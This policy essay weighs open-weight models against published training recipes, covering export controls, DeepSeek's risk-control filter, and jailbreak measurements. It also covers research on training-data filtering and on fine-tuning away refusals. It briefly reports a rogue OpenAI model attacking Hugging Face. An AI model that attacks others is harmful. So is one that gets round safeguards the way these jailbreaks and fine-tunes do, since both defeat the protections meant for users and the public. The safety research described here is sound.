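A closed model stays under its developer's control because it runs on machines the developer owns or rents. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). If the weights had been public, the same order would have shut down Anthropic's own service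 but not the downloaded copies.

In July, US lawmakers proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Such a switch would also work mainly on closed models, because people who download a model's weights choose the software that runs them and can leave the switch out.

### A file and a method

Weights are a file with fixed abilities. Anyone with the hardware can use them at once. R1's weights still cannot be recalled, but this matters less each year as newer models overtake R1.

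A recipe is knowledge that people can apply to base models released after it was published. Ant's researchers did this in 2026 when they used several of DeepSeek's settings to train Ring-Zero. Recipes also improve as they spread. If DeepSeek withdrew its paper, the corrected formulas and working code from DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and other projects would still be public.

But a recipe is useless without chips, data and a skilled team, and a government can restrict some of these even after the recipe is public.

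### Publishing one and withholding the other

If a developer publishes a recipe but keeps the weights private, the amount of protection depends on what it would cost someone else to make similar weights. If DeepSeek had published V3-Base and a complete recipe but kept R1 private, an outside group would have needed about $294,000 of computing to repeat the successful runs, plus the cost of its own failed runs. That would have stopped most individuals, but few companies and no governments.

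Withholding the base model as well makes replication more expensive. The American startup Arcee AI, which has about 30 employees, trained its open-weight model Trinity Large in 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with a budget of roughly $20 million, according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper. The run took about 1.6 million GPU-hours, or 11 times what DeepSeek reported for R1's post-training. Trinity Large trails the leading closed models on many benchmarks, but the $20 million was enough to produce a capable base model to which a team could then apply a published recipe.

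Keeping weights private therefore delays replication, especially of larger models. Outsiders needed a year and a half to repeat the R1-Zero step at full scale, even though V3-Base was public.

Most open-weight developers do the opposite, publishing the model but withholding much of the recipe, especially the data. Withholding the recipe gives almost no protection against misuse of the model itself, since anyone with the weights has all of the model's capabilities. Outsiders can also fine-tune the model, as Perplexity did with R1, or use it to generate training examples for other models, as Hugging Face did.

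Keeping the recipe private mainly slows competitors who want to build the next model. The delay could be substantial for agents such as Reflection's Beam, because competitors would have to build their own training environments. Keeping the recipe private also makes it harder for outsiders to audit the model, and does very little to hinder people who want to misuse it.

### The safeguards that DeepSeek's users don't download

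DeepSeek's own service adds a second layer of protection that is not part of R1's weights. The company calls it a risk control system. After each exchange, a program compares the user's request with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek's V3 model with a list of eleven safety standards. V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them, and the system can then withdraw the answer.

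Guo and colleagues measured the system's effect. They wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of unsafe content, such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions in total. They combined these at random with 2,232 jailbreak prompts. GPT-4o labeled the answers as safe, unsafe or rejected, and its labels matched human ones in more than 95% of the cases the researchers sampled.

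| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary questions (%) | Unsafe answers, jailbreak prompts (%) | Rejections, jailbreak prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
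| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

Under jailbreak prompts, R1 gave unsafe answers in 85.9% of cases on its own and in 4.3% with the risk control system. The system lowers the rate by blocking answers and does not improve the answers the model writes. With the system, 87.3% of responses were rejections and 8.4% were safe, informative answers, compared with 12.2% safe, informative answers from R1 alone.

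Guo and colleagues conclude that open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no risk control system. That explains the difference between R1's two rows, but it doesn't explain why R1 alone did so much worse than other models. Qwen2.5 also has open weights, and its 29.7% is about the same as GPT-4o's 30.4%. V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model as R1, gave unsafe answers less than half as often. Something in R1's post-training probably made it easier to manipulate. (The comparison with closed models isn't quite fair, since their developers may run filters of their own. Guo and colleagues presume that OpenAI does so for o1.)

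Guo and colleagues advise companies that offer R1 to their customers to build a similar system with their own safety standards. Many would want to change DeepSeek's list, which requires answers to comply with local policies and forbids advice on getting around network restrictions. But companies do not have to add a filter, and someone who wants dangerous answers will leave it out.

The refusals that a developer trains into a model do travel with the weights, but further fine-tuning can weaken them.

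### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

If outsiders can undo a model's refusals, a developer may do better to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering a base model's training text. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

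Their filter has two stages. The first searches documents for terms associated with biological threats. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. In the second stage, a small language model reads the rest and decides which to remove. This stage took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the first.

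To find out what the models had learned, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about biology that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that didn't show them the answer choices together, and their general knowledge didn't suffer.

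The filtered models also resisted the researchers' attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the base model is finished, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics. This matters for open weights because many users who fine-tune a model don't want to remove its safeguards but may do so by accident.

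The protection has limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defense in the study withstood further training combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find such documents may not need the model's help.
- The attacks were small. Each took about 34 GPU-hours, so the results don't show how long a filtered model would resist a well-funded team.
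- The models were small too, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains.
- Filtering suits knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. It would be much harder to remove a model's ability to attack software without also making it worse at programming.

The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training text, on the theory that a misinformed model would be even safer. It didn't help, and further training on this false information often raised the filtered models' scores.

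Filtering can protect one set of weights but not a recipe, because anyone who trains a new base model can leave the filter out. The main source of text for O'Brien and colleagues' experiments is public, and they released an unfiltered model for comparison. DeepSeek started R1's reasoning training from a finished base model, so the chance to filter that model's training data had already passed. A group that applied R1's recipe to a filtered base model would keep some of the protection if it didn't put the removed material back in.

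### Testing the worst version of a model

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Safety tests usually examine a model as its developer releases it, which can be misleading when others can change it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore built the most dangerous versions of the larger model they could. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of several million dollars but couldn't train such a model from scratch. One version no longer refused requests, and others had extra training in biology or hacking.

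OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could alter the model to reach the level OpenAI calls "High", at which it could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered models fell short of that level in both biology and hacking. They generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below "High".

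The other question was whether the release would add much to what open models could already do. On most biology tests, some existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528, the updated R1, when both could search the web. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given the competing models the same extra training, so the real difference is probably smaller.

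OpenAI's results on filtering are less encouraging than those O'Brien and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained on all of it. The findings are compatible because a model can learn a fact from half as many documents, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document.

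OpenAI also treated the weights and the recipe differently. It published gpt-oss but kept the altered models private, and it described their training only in general terms to avoid instructing attackers.

This kind of testing gives a developer one chance to stop before releasing weights, which can't be undone, but the results can go out of date. Better training methods may later make the same weights more capable than OpenAI could in 2025. The tests also relied on OpenAI's own judgment, although SecureBio ran part of them.

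Research on safer open weights continued in 2026. Anthropic calls its work with the research company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" promising but gives no results.

### Rules in Europe, China and the United States

Governments have mostly written rules for models and for the chips that run them. China's draft is unusual because it would also control unpublished parts of a recipe.

| | Weights | Recipes |
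|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fewer duties for openly licensed models, unless they pose a systemic risk | Requires a public summary of the training content |
| China's draft of October 2026 | License needed to export the most advanced models; weights already public are exempt | License needed for unpublished code, checkpoints and training methods; published papers are exempt |
| US measures in late 2026 | No ban; American open models left out of voluntary government testing | No limit on publishing; chip controls restrict who can apply them |

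The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and companies that build on the models. Article 53 exempts a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a free and open-source license that lets people use, change and share it. A license that allows only research or noncommercial use doesn't qualify. An exempt developer must still have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

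The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. For R1's base model, that gives

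$$6 \times (37\times10^{9}) \times (14.8\times10^{12}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}$$

or about a third of the threshold, and R1's post-training added little. On computing alone, a model like R1 could therefore qualify for the exemption. The largest Chinese models of 2026 could not, since Epoch AI puts them at about $2\times10^{25}$.

The documentation that open developers can skip covers training methods, data and computing, so a company that publishes its weights may owe regulators less information about its recipe than one that sells access to a closed model. Outsiders often can't learn these things from R1's weights, which weakens the case for the exemption. The duties apply to developers that put a model on the market, so they don't cover publishing only a recipe.

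**China.** On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft covers the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- It took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train. No Chinese model was thought to have reached this level by October 20.
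- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety. The draft doesn't say whose rankings count.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower scope, linking at least the size threshold to models trained on "important data". This means data whose leak could harm national security or the economy.

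Companies would need a license to export the weights of such a model, its key checkpoints, source code, architecture design and techniques for more efficient training. A ministry spokesperson confirmed in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. The new rules therefore don't cover R1's weights or the *Nature* paper, which an export license requirement could not recall anyway.

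The draft would mainly affect future releases. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The spokesperson also promised automatic licensing for open-source development, so companies could go ahead once registered. The registration requirement took effect immediately. On October 22, an account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Foreign customers can still use controlled models through websites and apps, because the draft doesn't treat that as an export.

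If officials approve open releases routinely, the rules will mostly give Beijing a record of what leaves the country and a way to stop a particular release. If they hesitate, developers may find it easiest to publish the weights and a short paper and withhold the checkpoints and code, which are already the parts of R1 that auditors and replicators miss most. The public consultation ran until November 15 (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

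The US government has been stricter with closed American models than with open ones. A framework that the White House showed to AI companies on August 4 asks developers to submit models with leading hacking abilities for testing before release. It is voluntary and applies only to closed American models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Officials may still review an open model later if its abilities jump, but the weights could already be public by then, and a bad result would come too late to prevent their release.

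The US government hasn't banned Chinese open models either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed firms. In November, officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A disclosure rule might discourage a company like Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, but it wouldn't affect criminals who use the models.

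The US restricts recipes only indirectly, by limiting access to chips. A Commerce Department rule of November 16 requires a license to supply chips to any data center that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100s. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The government never enforced that earlier rule, which would have controlled the export of some closed models' weights but not published weights.

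A cluster just below the new limit would be about as large as Hugging Face's, which is big enough to repeat R1-Zero's training but far too small to repeat Beam's. Chip controls therefore can't stop a determined group from applying a recipe like R1's, but they can greatly slow the use of newer, more demanding recipes.

### The argument over open models in 2026

On July 24, 2026, as American officials discussed restrictions on Chinese models, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. The letter is mainly about weights. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but urges lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions". It addresses recipes only by asking for public investment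 in shared datasets and tools and by defending distillation as an ordinary technique.

The letter's strongest argument is that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models, and those who depend on a few closed models have to accept the limits their developers set. Hugging Face had just run into such limits. AsiaOne reports that when a rogue OpenAI model attacked the company in July, the company turned to a Chinese open model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

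Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. He also thinks that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. But he disputes the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He expects the opposite in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defense would take years.

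Both could be right about different capabilities. A software company can send out a fix within days of learning about a flaw, so giving defenders a good model may be worth the risk of giving attackers the same one. No comparable fix exists for a new biological virus. A single policy for all open weights would ignore this difference, which is a reason to test each model for specific dangers.

Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the tests would have to apply worldwide to work. Tech Policy Press also rejects bans but argues that open models shouldn't be exempt from duties to reduce risk. I think they are right about testing. Testing before release is more valuable for an open model, because a closed model's developer can correct a mistake afterward. However, the White House framework leaves out American open models.

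These tests would apply to weights. Amodei also proposes stricter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, which would make recipes harder to use by limiting the computing power and training examples available to those trying to follow them. He doesn't propose restricting the publication of methods.

The Hindustan Times article *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies build models, and Amodei's remedies favor companies that already have plenty of computing power. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models and later signed a letter defending distillation. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

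Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, had suggested a less direct approach a week before the letter. He considers open models ungovernable after release but sees no need to ban them. According to LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* (2026), he suggested that government agencies could issue guidance that creates enough legal uncertainty for regulated companies to avoid Chinese models. Amodei's objection to a ban applies here too, because such guidance would deter banks and hospitals but not attackers.

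Many defenders of open release argue that a new model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the dangers that already exist. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. If a similar model is already public, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives users of substantial benefits. The argument also works for recipes, including R1's, since Moonshot published a comparable one the same week.

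This argument weakens when many developers use it in turn. Suppose each new model scores 4 points higher on a test of dangerous knowledge than the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the score has risen by 40 points. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, among other models, and another developer can now compare its own model with gpt-oss. A fixed limit, like OpenAI's "High" level, prevents this drift if developers refuse to cross it even when a competitor already has.

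In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject the simple choice between open and closed models. They argue that current rules aren't ready for models that can't be recalled once they are released and whose safeguards users can bypass. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they recommend technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation by society.

Instead of simply choosing whether to publish a model's weights, a developer could release the model in steps. It could first offer the model through an interface, then give the weights to selected testers, and publish them only if no serious problem turns up. Some companies already do part of this, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 and Reflection with Beam. The delay is useful only if the developer gives testers enough access and is willing to cancel publication.

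Developers can also release a recipe in stages. DeepSeek did so in effect by publishing many of R1's settings eight months after it outlined the recipe, although outsiders had matched its smaller trial long before then. A developer could also preserve most of a recipe's scientific value by publishing the general method and withholding only the dangerous parts, such as training environments for hacking.

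*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that policymakers should pay more attention to companies that give others access to models. Few people have the hardware to run R1 themselves, so many use it through a hosting company. A government could require those companies to add filters and watch for misuse, which could restore some of the safeguards lost when a model's weights are released.

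Export controls on the weights themselves would do more damage. Just Security warns that they would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would effectively end open access. It recommends judging each open model individually.

Rules for hosting companies would leave open access intact and apply to any model, whatever recipe produced it. They would not cover people who run models on their own hardware, a group that grows as small models improve.
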